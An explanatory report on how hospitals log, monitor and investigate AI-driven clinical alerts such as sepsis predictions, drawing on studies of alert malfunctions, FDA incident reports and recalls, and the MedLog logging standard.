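# Monitoring and audit trails for AI triggers in clinical care, and how their errors are investigated

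## From an AI score to a clinical action: the chain and the records it leaves

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) models to start or prompt steps in patient care. The model outputs that do this are called triggers, and they may page a nurse about possible sepsis, add a warning to a prescription or suggest that a doctor reconsider a diagnosis. Most triggers reach staff through the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a hospital's patient data, orders and notes. If a trigger is wrong or late, or if staff ignore it, investigators depend on the audit trail, a time-ordered set of records, to reconstruct what the system did, who saw it and what followed.

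Sepsis alerts are a common example. Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of a sepsis model from the EHR vendor Epic Systems, according to company figures cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More detail is public about COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that went live in two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly every step between a patient's data and a nurse's response. Studies from other hospitals show how such steps fail.

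### One sepsis alert, link by link

The chain begins when someone takes a measurement and enters it in the record. At a South Korean cancer hospital, Han, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System*, found that vital signs reached the record an average of 44.7 minutes after measurement when nurses typed them in, and 4.3 minutes after when devices sent them wirelessly. A model that runs during the delay uses older values, so an investigator needs both the time of measurement and the time of entry. The EHR stores the measurements in its flowsheets (the grids where staff chart vital signs) and result tables.

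The next step is the data feed. The COMPOSER server gets a current list of patients from a stream of admission, discharge and transfer messages, and requests their data from the EHR once an hour. A lost message could drop a patient from the list, and a faulty translation between databases could give the model a wrong or empty value. Stanford's engineers had to translate between databases for DEPLOYR, their system for running researchers' models inside the EHR, because the research database used for training was derived from the live one through several transformations (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023, *DEPLOYR*).

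An AI score based on old data can mislead even when the data feed works. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for logging each use of a medical AI model, and describes tests of it at sites including an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the Bern model's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. A clinician could easily mistake the falling score for a sign that the patient was improving.

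COMPOSER calculates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If a patient's data look too unlike the training data, it returns "indeterminate" instead. The absence of an alert can therefore mean low risk or no usable prediction. Investigators can tell which from the model server log. Stanford's version, the "inference store", keeps each output with patient identifiers, timestamps and the input values. COMPOSER also writes its score and the main contributing factors to an EHR flowsheet, which is easier for clinicians to find but holds less information.

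A score triggers an alert only above a threshold. UC San Diego chose a threshold meant to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Thresholds do not carry over between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases with Epic's model required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, after each had tuned the model to its own patients. A score of 30 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a stored score is hard to interpret without the threshold used at the time.

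Suppression rules then hold some alerts back. COMPOSER's alert did not fire for patients in comfort care or those who had already begun the sepsis bundle, a standard set of tests and treatments. The alert also stayed off for 8 hours after a nurse answered "no infection suspected" and for 12 hours after either of the other answers. This spares nurses repeat alerts, but one mistaken dismissal can keep the alert off while a patient gets worse. Epic's model has a different gap, because hospitals follow the company's advice to discard its scores in the first hour if no complete blood count is available. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis during that gap.

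The EHR's alert table records many alert events that nobody saw. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 51 million alert events of all kinds in Mayo Clinic's hospital settings over six months. Of these, 92.7% came from passive alerts, which do not interrupt anyone, or from alerts that never appeared on a screen.

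Delivering an alert is a separate step, and it can fail completely. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 trial in a Mayo Clinic intensive care unit in Florida, where software randomly assigned sepsis alerts to pagers, EHR notifications or clinicians' own phones and tablets. None of the 22 alerts assigned to phones and tablets arrived there, because the software could not detect the required app on the devices and rerouted every alert to a pager. A log of the assignments alone would not have shown this failure. A paging log records that a message was sent, but a one-way pager returns no evidence that anyone read it. Counts from the two logs can also differ even when nothing has failed. For example, in the emergency department described in *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform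 for Optimal Sepsis Care*, one alert could page several people.

COMPOSER's alert appears only within the EHR, and only when a nurse has the patient's chart open, which may be well after the score crosses the threshold. To find out who could have seen the alert and when, an investigator checks the EHR audit log, which records who used the system, when, from where and what they did. Some hospitals display scores less prominently, as a column in a patient list. The audit log may then show that a doctor opened the list, but not whether the doctor looked at the column.

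Nurses at UC San Diego could answer that they suspected no infection, that treatment was in progress or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They left about 5.9% of alerts unanswered, and more than half of their answers were "will notify", which records an intention. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) reports that in seven cancer clinics with a smoking alert, staff clicked to confirm that they had done the screening in 55% of encounters, but the chart contained the results in only 32%. Response times are no more reliable. In the Mayo trial, clinicians took a median of 102 minutes to acknowledge a page and 169 minutes to acknowledge an EHR notification, and some did so after finishing the treatment bundle. Dziadzko and colleagues concluded that these times probably do not show when clinicians became aware of the alert.

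Orders, doses and test results are stored in separate tables. An order that a doctor signs inside an alert is linked to that alert. If a nurse phones the doctor about the alert and the doctor then orders antibiotics from the usual screen, the order has no such link. The outcome also needs care, because sepsis cases are reconstructed from records. UC San Diego counted a case when a patient had a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and a defined rise in an organ failure score. Definitions like this one, which require treatment, miss patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

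### Why one record is not enough

| Record | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model server log | Time, inputs and output of each run | Whether anyone received or saw the output |
| Alert table | Time of firing, time and type of response, orders signed inside the alert | The model's full inputs; patients who stayed below the threshold |
| Paging log | Recipient and time of sending | Whether the recipient read the page |
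| EHR audit log | Who opened or changed what, and when | The model's workings; conversations; reasons |
| Order, medication and result tables | What staff ordered, gave and found | Why they did it |

These records are often in separate systems, each with its own identifiers and clock. Noori and colleagues point out that the EHR audit log, which seems the natural record to build on, does not capture the use of AI models. The scoping review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 22 articles noting that such logs omit activity outside the EHR, and 13 reporting that they contain too little detail for complex workflows.

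The logs are also hard to read. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) had a doctor click through the charts of simulated patients while a data manager searched the logs for the codes that matched each action. They then applied the method to 799 real alerts sent to primary care doctors and found that someone other than the addressee had opened 21.5% of them.

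*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* explains that Epic's first sepsis model counted antibiotic orders among its inputs, so its score rose after a doctor had ordered treatment. Without exact times in the record, that high score looks like a successful warning that came before the order.

### Language models and agents

COMPOSER and Epic's model are prediction models. They compute a score from structured data, and an alert fires when the score crosses a threshold. Such models often run on a timer. A large language model, which takes in and produces text, is more likely to run after an event, such as a doctor signing a note. The trigger it produces may be a comment that the note does not mention an abnormal result. Often there is no score or threshold, so someone has to read the comment to decide whether it was a warning and whether it was right.

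A language model can also give different answers to the same question. UC San Diego uses one to extract facts from charts for sepsis quality reports. Noori and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same patient and question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% of the time on whether the patient had severe sepsis. Investigators who rerun the model may therefore get an answer that the clinician never saw.

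Some systems, known as agents, work in several steps. They search the chart, retrieve a guideline, draft a recommendation and perhaps prepare an order. If the search returns the wrong patient's potassium result, the recommendation can be logical and still dangerous. Such an error is hard to find from the final text alone, so the log has to keep the intermediate steps and link them to one another.

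### Measures of performance

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients, 50 develop sepsis. A model flags 200 patients, 40 who develop sepsis and 160 who do not. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of triggers after which the predicted event occurs, is 40 out of 200, or 20%. COMPOSER had almost the same figures in earlier work, with a positive predictive value of 20.1% at a sensitivity of 80%.

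The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. It does not depend on a threshold, and random scoring would give 0.5. The 50 patients with sepsis and the 950 without form 47,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 42,750 of them.

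Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 30% and 30 of them develop sepsis, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 15 do, the model predicts twice the actual risk. A model can rank patients well and still give misleading percentages. For example, halving every prediction would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would keep the same order.

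Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. Suppose a year later only 10 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, while the model still catches 80% of cases and flags the same share of patients without sepsis. It now flags 8 patients with sepsis and about 167 without, so its positive predictive value has dropped below 5%. This can happen without any change to the software or the AUROC.

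Differences between hospitals show the same effect. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Epic's model had a higher AUROC at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.92 against 0.85) but a lower positive predictive value (20% against 26%), probably in large part because sepsis was much rarer in Cleveland. Whether the positive predictive value is calculated per hospital encounter or per prediction matters even more. Across the four systems, it was 13% to 26% per encounter, but 2% to 4% for single predictions, which the model makes every 15 minutes, when the team counted only sepsis within the next four hours.

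### Monitoring, auditing and root-cause analysis

Monitoring looks for changes across many cases. The COMPOSER team tracks the median of every input against limits drawn from the training data, and regularly recalculates sensitivity and positive predictive value. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals also track alert burden, overrides, time to action, later tests and treatments, and differences between patient groups. All this requires recording the same few fields for every patient, including those who never triggered an alert, because otherwise missed cases cannot be counted.

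ERA's *Audit*, from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an audit as a systematic and independent process for weighing evidence against set criteria. For example, an auditor might check whether COMPOSER's alert stayed off for 8 hours after a "no infection suspected" answer. The auditor would need the written rule, the dates on which it applied and records that nobody could have altered afterwards. A system can pass such an audit and still serve patients badly if the rule itself is poor.

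Root-cause analysis explains a single event. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes it as a structured method for analyzing serious adverse events, with the aim of finding the system faults behind individual mistakes. It covers few patients but needs detailed records of each case: the exact inputs, the model version, the threshold, what the screen displayed, and every click and order, timestamped by the same clock.

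An investigation also needs people's accounts. In April 2023, overrides of a Mayo Clinic alert about infection precautions rose sharply. A technical group examined the alert and found no logical error or software change. Al Wahsh and colleagues learned from interviews that several factors contributed to the rise, including Mayo's recent decision to end universal masking for COVID-19, which no alert log recorded.

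## What reports of failed alerts and device incidents show

The Mayo Clinic alert kept working as designed while conditions around it changed. Alerts can also break, and some of the best-documented cases come from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs four failures there, based on full access to the source code, the alert logs and the people who had built the system. These alerts used fixed rules, not AI, but AI triggers rely on the same drug codes, software upgrades and alert tables, so similar faults can affect them.

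### Alerts that stopped or misfired

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often disturbs the thyroid. The hospital's EHR recommended a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. Patients who started later had the new code, but no alert was due until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore held steady for a year and then slowly fell. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients during a demonstration. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

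The team then charted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and noticed that one, about lead tests for two-year-olds, had abruptly begun firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had kept firing throughout.

Poor records made the cause hard to find. Engineers were supposed to note every rule change in a separate database, but it had no entry for this rule after 2006. By reading the source code, the team found a little-known automatic log of rule changes, but because of a software fault it did not show the order or dates of the edits. The team then had backup tapes restored from a month before the failure and a month after, and read the rule as it had stood then. Someone had added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions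 as false, so the alert could never fire. The researchers never learned why the conditions were added, but they suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

The other two failures produced too many alerts. In the third case, a software upgrade included code cleanup that should not have affected users, but reminders of all kinds appeared for the wrong patients. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears. In the fourth case, a drug classification service developed a database fault after its server restarted and began returning empty lists for antiplatelet drugs, which prevent clots and include aspirin. The EHR then recommended an antiplatelet drug for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one.

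| Alert | Estimated error in the number of alerts | Duration | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | 9,774 too few | Over three years | A chance demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | 176,708 too few | 850 days | A chart of daily counts |
| All reminders, after the upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Complaints from users |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Complaints from users |

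The researchers made these estimates by fitting a linear model to each alert's daily counts in normal periods, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. They then compared its predictions with the actual counts during the fault. The estimates are numbers of alerts. Far fewer patients were involved, because the system could generate the same alert again each time a new user opened the chart. The estimates also don't show whether any child with lead poisoning went untested.

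Users reported both surges in alerts almost at once but neither of the gaps. Doctors know that something is wrong when they see a mammogram reminder for a baby, but they have little reason to suspect a problem when a reminder that was due doesn't appear.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions after an EHR upgrade, and 18 after changes to codes or data fields. User reports had exposed malfunctions at 24 of the sites, and reviews of alert performance at only six. Eighteen respondents had little or no confidence that their checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, so officers with a bad experience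 may have been more likely to answer, but they could not report malfunctions that their hospitals had never discovered.

Later collections of cases suggest that Boston was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organizations and EHR systems. They also identified another cause, which was moving alert rules from one computing environment to another. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving a drug's route, the way a patient takes it. A common mistake was to include routes that deliver little of the drug to the bloodstream, so that, for example, a rule meant for tablets and injections might also fire for eye drops. Some of the faults caused false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have fired.

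### The surge of sepsis alerts in spring 2020

A fixed rule with a wrong drug code may stop firing altogether, whereas a prediction model usually still returns a score, which may look plausible. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that even a routine EHR update can change how the system defines a variable and cause a model to make wrong predictions. They call the general problem dataset shift, which is broader than drift because it also covers moving a model to a new setting. The causes they list include new laboratory tests, hospital mergers and changes in when doctors use standard sets of orders.

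The letter's main example is Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the hospital switched off the model's alerts because nurses had said there were too many. According to the letter, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alerts had become spurious. The hospital's AI governing committee made the decision, and its chair co-wrote the letter.

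Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the surge across four health systems, including Michigan. For every hospital, they applied an alert threshold of 6 to the model's scores and counted no more than one alert per patient per day. This made the hospitals comparable, but the counts may differ from the number of alerts each hospital actually sent. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients, or 9%. Three weeks after it, they had 1,363 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 21%.

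Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many healthier patients were no longer there. This would have raised the share of patients with alerts even if the model had behaved the same way, but it could not have increased the number of alerts. Even if none of the absent patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, or from COVID-19 patients whom the model wrongly flagged as having sepsis.

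Neither publication establishes which it was. The letter calls the alerts spurious but doesn't report how many patients with alerts had sepsis, and Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. Comparing the positive predictive value before and after the first COVID-19 case would have largely answered the question. Switching the alerts off may have been sensible either way, because staff were under great pressure and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. Even a correct alert might therefore have prompted the wrong steps for a patient with COVID-19.

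At Michigan, as with the Boston surges, staff raised the problem. A hospital can also track the share of patients with alerts without knowing anyone's diagnosis. Across the 24 hospitals, this share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks. It was 11% one week after the first case, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. A simple chart would probably have shown the change before Michigan turned the alerts off, but it could not have shown the cause.

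### What incident reports to the FDA contain

Few failures get the kind of investigation that the Boston team carried out. For a wider view, researchers use MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must by law file these reports, and others may do so voluntarily. Researchers studying AI incidents search the database for products that the FDA has authorized as AI devices, most of which analyze medical images. Their counts would therefore not include a sepsis model that a hospital built for itself and never submitted to the FDA.

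Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that 25.2% were possibly related to the AI and that 34.5% contained too little information to tell. Depending on the unclear cases, the share possibly related to the AI could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described harm, 9% a disruption of care and 4% a near miss. The main problem was the data going into the device in 82% of the reports, the device's own software in 11% (nearly always an algorithm error), and how people used the device in 7%. However, in most of the data cases the device captured no data, often because of a mechanical fault.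 A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

Reports of use problems were rare in that analysis but described harm more often (10 of 18) than reports of device problems (33 of 248). In five cases, people having a heart attack got a normal rhythm reading from a home heart monitor, which can detect some irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. The difference may partly reflect what gets reported, because people may not report a mistake that hurt nobody. Manufacturers also wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and they have an interest in whether the device or the user is blamed.

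The largest of these collections has serious gaps. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared the gaps in 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with those in reports on medical devices in general.

| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
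| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

An investigator needs the date and place of an incident to find the matching entries in a hospital's logs. AI may not be the reason these reports have more gaps. A blood glucose meter sold directly to consumers accounts for 275 of the 943 reports, and its users may have little reason to answer a manufacturer's questions. In one case, the manufacturer noted that the user had refused to help troubleshoot.

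Some of the completed fields are misleading. The database classes two of the 943 events as deaths, but both reports describe the death as unrelated to the device. In another report, a heart scan analysis gave a false negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The database classes this event as an injury, although the manufacturer traced the error to one of its analysts and found no fault in the software. Babic and colleagues call the injury label a misclassification. That is debatable from a hospital's point of view, because it receives one result and cannot separate the analyst's part from the software's.

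Two reports in the collection closely resemble failures of hospital alerts. Both concern a platform that lets clinicians follow patients' heart monitors remotely, and in both the system failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Such a failure could easily lead to a death, but neither patient came to serious harm, so a ranking based on the number or severity of reports would rate the product as safe.

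Many errors of prediction models are never reported. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction is not clearly wrong, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. Poor calibration appears only across many patients, so a database that collects one event at a time cannot record it.

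Studies have counted between 266 and 943 reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports for 36 devices, of which 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. The totals differ partly because the studies cover different years and use different lists of AI devices. Researchers also have to match reports to products by device and manufacturer names, which is error-prone.

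### Recalls

A recall shows that a manufacturer or regulator considered a problem serious enough to act on. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a study with a slightly later cut-off, which linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events and found that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

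Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Among the 43 recalled devices, the most common problems involved usage (12 devices), software (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). Nine had a report coded "insufficient information". Devices with such a report had roughly three times the hazard of recall, though the estimate is very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.90 to 12.87).

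The study's search found no MAUDE report and no European notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may exist under names that the search missed. Still, anyone relying on these two sources would have had no warning of about half of the recalls.

### What hospitals report

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report safety events whether or not they harm patients. Its Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency, received more than 300,000 reports in 2024, and about 96% of its reports concern events without serious harm. The Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) identified very few reports in which AI caused or contributed to the event, though one might expect frequent failures of AI triggers to appear in this data. In most of the sampled reports that mentioned AI, the technology had helped to prevent or detect a problem, for example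 by finding something on an image that a radiologist had missed.

Several reports involved systems that predict when a patient at risk of falling is about to get out of bed. The systems alerted staff, who could not reach the patients in time. In another case, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to find an urgent one. A count of wrong predictions would not include either kind of event.

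The Authority suspects its numbers are too low. Its analysts may not recognize a case unless the report mentions AI or names the product, and the person writing the report may not know that the software uses AI. A clinician may also follow a poor recommendation without anyone realizing it until much later. The Authority now asks staff to write "AI" in the report, name the software and describe the full context.

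What counts as an event can also be unclear. In the Betsy Lehman Center interview *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, the Authority's director of data science asks whether staff should file a report when a clinician rejects an unsuitable AI recommendation. Many clinicians may see such rejections as a normal part of using the software. If so, the reports leave out most of the errors that people catch, which staff can often learn from without a patient being harmed.

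Staff also have to notice an error before they can report it. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research center at the hospital group MedStar Health, described a simulation in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. When a draft contained an error, 75% of them missed it. MedStar's reporting system lets staff flag events in which AI may have played a part, and Duke Health is adding a similar option. Ratwani called MedStar's version "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem that began with AI (*Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Healthcare Innovation, 2026).

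One nurse at a Pennsylvania hospital discovered a hospital-wide paging failure that no other unit had detected. At about 10 p.m. on a Sunday, she noticed that her pager was not receiving heart monitor alarms for a patient with an irregular rhythm. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit, and none arrived. She posted a colleague at the monitor screen until engineers had restarted the system. The failure did not involve AI, but an AI trigger sent to the same pagers would not have arrived either.

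AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a 2026 survey in which ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates risks to patient safety, asked 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance about AI errors. Nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools they encountered most often were ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, so many of the errors may not have involved triggers. The percentages also count respondents rather than errors, so a leader who saw one error in a million outputs counts the same as one who saw hundreds.

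ECRI has since opened its Problem Reporting Network, which dates from 1972, to reports about AI. Clinicians can report errors, malfunctions and near misses for free and in confidence. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts then investigate and contact the person who filed the report, so they can fill in missing details while people still remember them.

### Why the reports give no rate of harm

A rate of harm is the number of patients harmed divided by the number exposed. Incident databases do not record how many patients a device was used on, so comparing devices by their number of reports can be very misleading. If one product has ten injury reports from use on a million patients and another has two from use on 10,000, the second has 20 times the reported rate of injury.

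The number of patients harmed is uncertain too, because nobody knows what share of injuries gets reported. The share can also differ between products and over time. Babic and colleagues point out that a manufacturer with many reports may simply be more diligent than its competitors. Pennsylvania's officials think a rise in reports more often reflects better reporting than more events.

Incident reports rarely establish cause. If a patient dies of sepsis without any warning from an AI system, the model may have given a low score, a suppression rule may have held the alert back, or the pager may have failed. A typical report contains none of the records that could show which happened, and it may not identify the software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received a new software version after authorization. If the report gives no date, an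 investigator cannot tell which version was running. Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI evaluation at Duke Health, says many hospitals cannot reliably link an event to a particular AI system.

Even with all these facts, an investigator would have to estimate what would have happened if the trigger had worked. The lead test alert in Boston failed for 850 days, and investigators found the cause using the backup tapes, but some doctors will have ordered the test without a reminder. To estimate how many children missed a test because of the fault, someone would have to compare testing rates among two-year-olds during those 850 days with the rates before and after, and then check how many of the untested children had high lead levels.

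## What a record of each AI trigger has to contain

In Boston, investigators needed backup tapes to find out why the lead test alert had stopped, because no usable record showed how its rule had changed. MedLog, the logging standard introduced earlier, is the most developed attempt to keep better records of AI models. Its developers published it in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They compare it to syslog, the format computers and network devices use to report events to a central server. MedLog records every run of a model, whether a clinician asked for the output or a timer started the run.

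### The nine fields

| Field | What it holds | Question an investigator cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifiers, time, protocol version | Which entries belong to this alert, and in what order did they occur? |
| Model | The model and version that ran | Was this the version the hospital had approved? |
| User | The person or program that started the run | Did a clinician ask for this output? |
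| Target | The patient or other subject of the output | Did the model assess the right patient? |
| Inputs | The data or prompt the model received | Did the model go wrong, or did it receive wrong data? |
| Artifacts | Intermediate results, such as retrieved documents | At which step did the error begin? |
| Outputs | What the clinician or patient was shown | What exactly did the nurse read? |
| Outcomes | Later actions and results | What happened to the patient afterwards? |
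| Feedback | Ratings, dismissals and comments | What did staff think of the alert at the time? |

The model field should include the version of the algorithm as well as the product name. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of MiWaves, an app that decided twice a day whether to send young adults a message about using less cannabis. During the study, the developers noticed that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They corrected the code, gave it a new version number and recorded the change, so anyone analyzing the data can separate the faulty decisions from the later ones. Ghosh and colleagues also advise tracking the code that prepares the data. A change in unit conversion can alter a hospital sepsis model's scores even if the model itself stays the same.

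Recording artifacts, such as intermediate answers, matters most for language models. UC San Diego's system for sepsis quality reports has its model answer each question seven times and takes the majority answer. If the log held only the final answer, a unanimous vote would look the same as a four-to-three vote.

### How messages form a record

The *MedLog API Specification*, from Zitnik Lab, a Harvard group that helped develop the protocol, defines five kinds of message. The start message contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Each later message has a header and adds an artifact, an output, an outcome or feedback. Software can add messages but cannot rewrite old ones, so a diagnosis that arrives three days after a prediction becomes a new message and leaves the prediction unchanged.

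This design also helps when a run fails. If the software sends the start message before the model begins its calculation and the server then crashes, the log still holds the time, the model version and the inputs, one of which may have caused the crash. A system that wrote its record only after issuing an alert would have no record of the run, and the patient would look like someone the model had never assessed.

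MedLog uses a run identifier to link messages about the same run, but version 0.0.1 of the specification makes this identifier optional. Every message must have its own event identifier, a time and a protocol version, but software could meet those requirements and still leave investigators unable to match an output to its inputs. A hospital that adopts MedLog should require the run identifier.

A second optional identifier, the parent identifier, is meant for work in several steps and identifies the earlier event that a message expands on. In the earlier example, where an agent retrieved the wrong patient's potassium result, the draft recommendation could list the search as its parent, which would lead an investigator back to the error. But a message can have only one parent, and a draft may be based on both a potassium result and a guideline, so the hospital would have to list the other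 sources inside the artifact. MedLog's developers acknowledge that it can be hard to say what counts as a single run of an agent, and they leave it to future work to show that the protocol can log such systems.

### One sepsis alert written out

The following record is invented. All its messages share one run identifier. The last column contains details that MedLog allows but does not specifically list, so a hospital would have to specify them.

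| Time | Message | Basic content | Details the hospital should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:02 | Start | Sepsis model 3.2, started by the hourly timer for patient P17; heart rate 118, lactate 2.9, white cell count 9.0 | Heart rate measured at 13:41 and entered at 13:52; lactate measured at 10:15; white cell count missing, so the software filled in 9.0 |
| 14:00:04 | Artifact | Score 0.71; main factors are heart rate and lactate | Threshold 0.60; no suppression rule active; alert sent to the EHR |
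| 14:23:40 | Output | "Possible sepsis: assess patient" | Time is that of display; nurse N8 saw the alert on opening the chart |
| 14:24:10 | Feedback | "Will notify doctor" | Nurse N8 answered |
| 15:06:00 | Outcome | Doctor D3 ordered a blood culture and antibiotics | Order placed outside the alert; linked because it came within three hours |
| 09:00:00 next day | Outcome | Patient met the sepsis criteria at 15:40 | Version of the sepsis definition used |

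This record shows that the score crossed the threshold at 14:00 but nobody saw the alert for almost 24 minutes. The delay arose because no nurse had the chart open, so retraining the model would not shorten it. The record also shows two weaknesses in the score, which used a lactate result that was nearly four hours old and a substitute value for a missing white cell count.

An outcome message cannot show whether a doctor ordered antibiotics because of an alert. The specification says the message attributes an outcome to an earlier run, but the message establishes only that the outcome came after the run. MedLog's developers recommend grading links between runs and outcomes by the strength of the evidence.

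### Where the specification leaves gaps

None of MedLog's nine fields is reserved for the alert threshold. A hospital could store the threshold with the model version or as an artifact, but it has to use the same place every time. Many hospitals change thresholds without changing the model, so the threshold needs its own version history.

Suppressed alarms are harder to reconstruct. In the Bern intensive care unit, an alarm silences further alarms for a set period, which lengthens for patients who remain at high risk. Whether a score triggers an alarm therefore depends on the alarms before it. If the log holds only the score and whether an alarm sounded, an investigator has to rebuild the timer from earlier entries. It is much simpler to record, for each score above the threshold that triggered no alarm, which rule suppressed it and when the suppression would end.

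The log must also cover runs that produced no alert. MedLog's output message is for content shown to a person, so a score that nobody saw belongs in an artifact. Without that artifact, a run that ended in a low score looks the same in the log as one that crashed, because both leave only a start message. A result such as COMPOSER's "indeterminate" needs an entry for the same reason.

The MedLog pilots differed in whether they recorded runs that produced no alert. The Bern pilot logged every prediction, one every five minutes for each patient. In Ho Chi Minh City, a model that watched for worsening tetanus created a record only when its predicted probability passed 50%. Those records were enough to study the alerts, but if a patient got worse without one, investigators could not tell from the log whether the model had given a probability of 49% or had not run.

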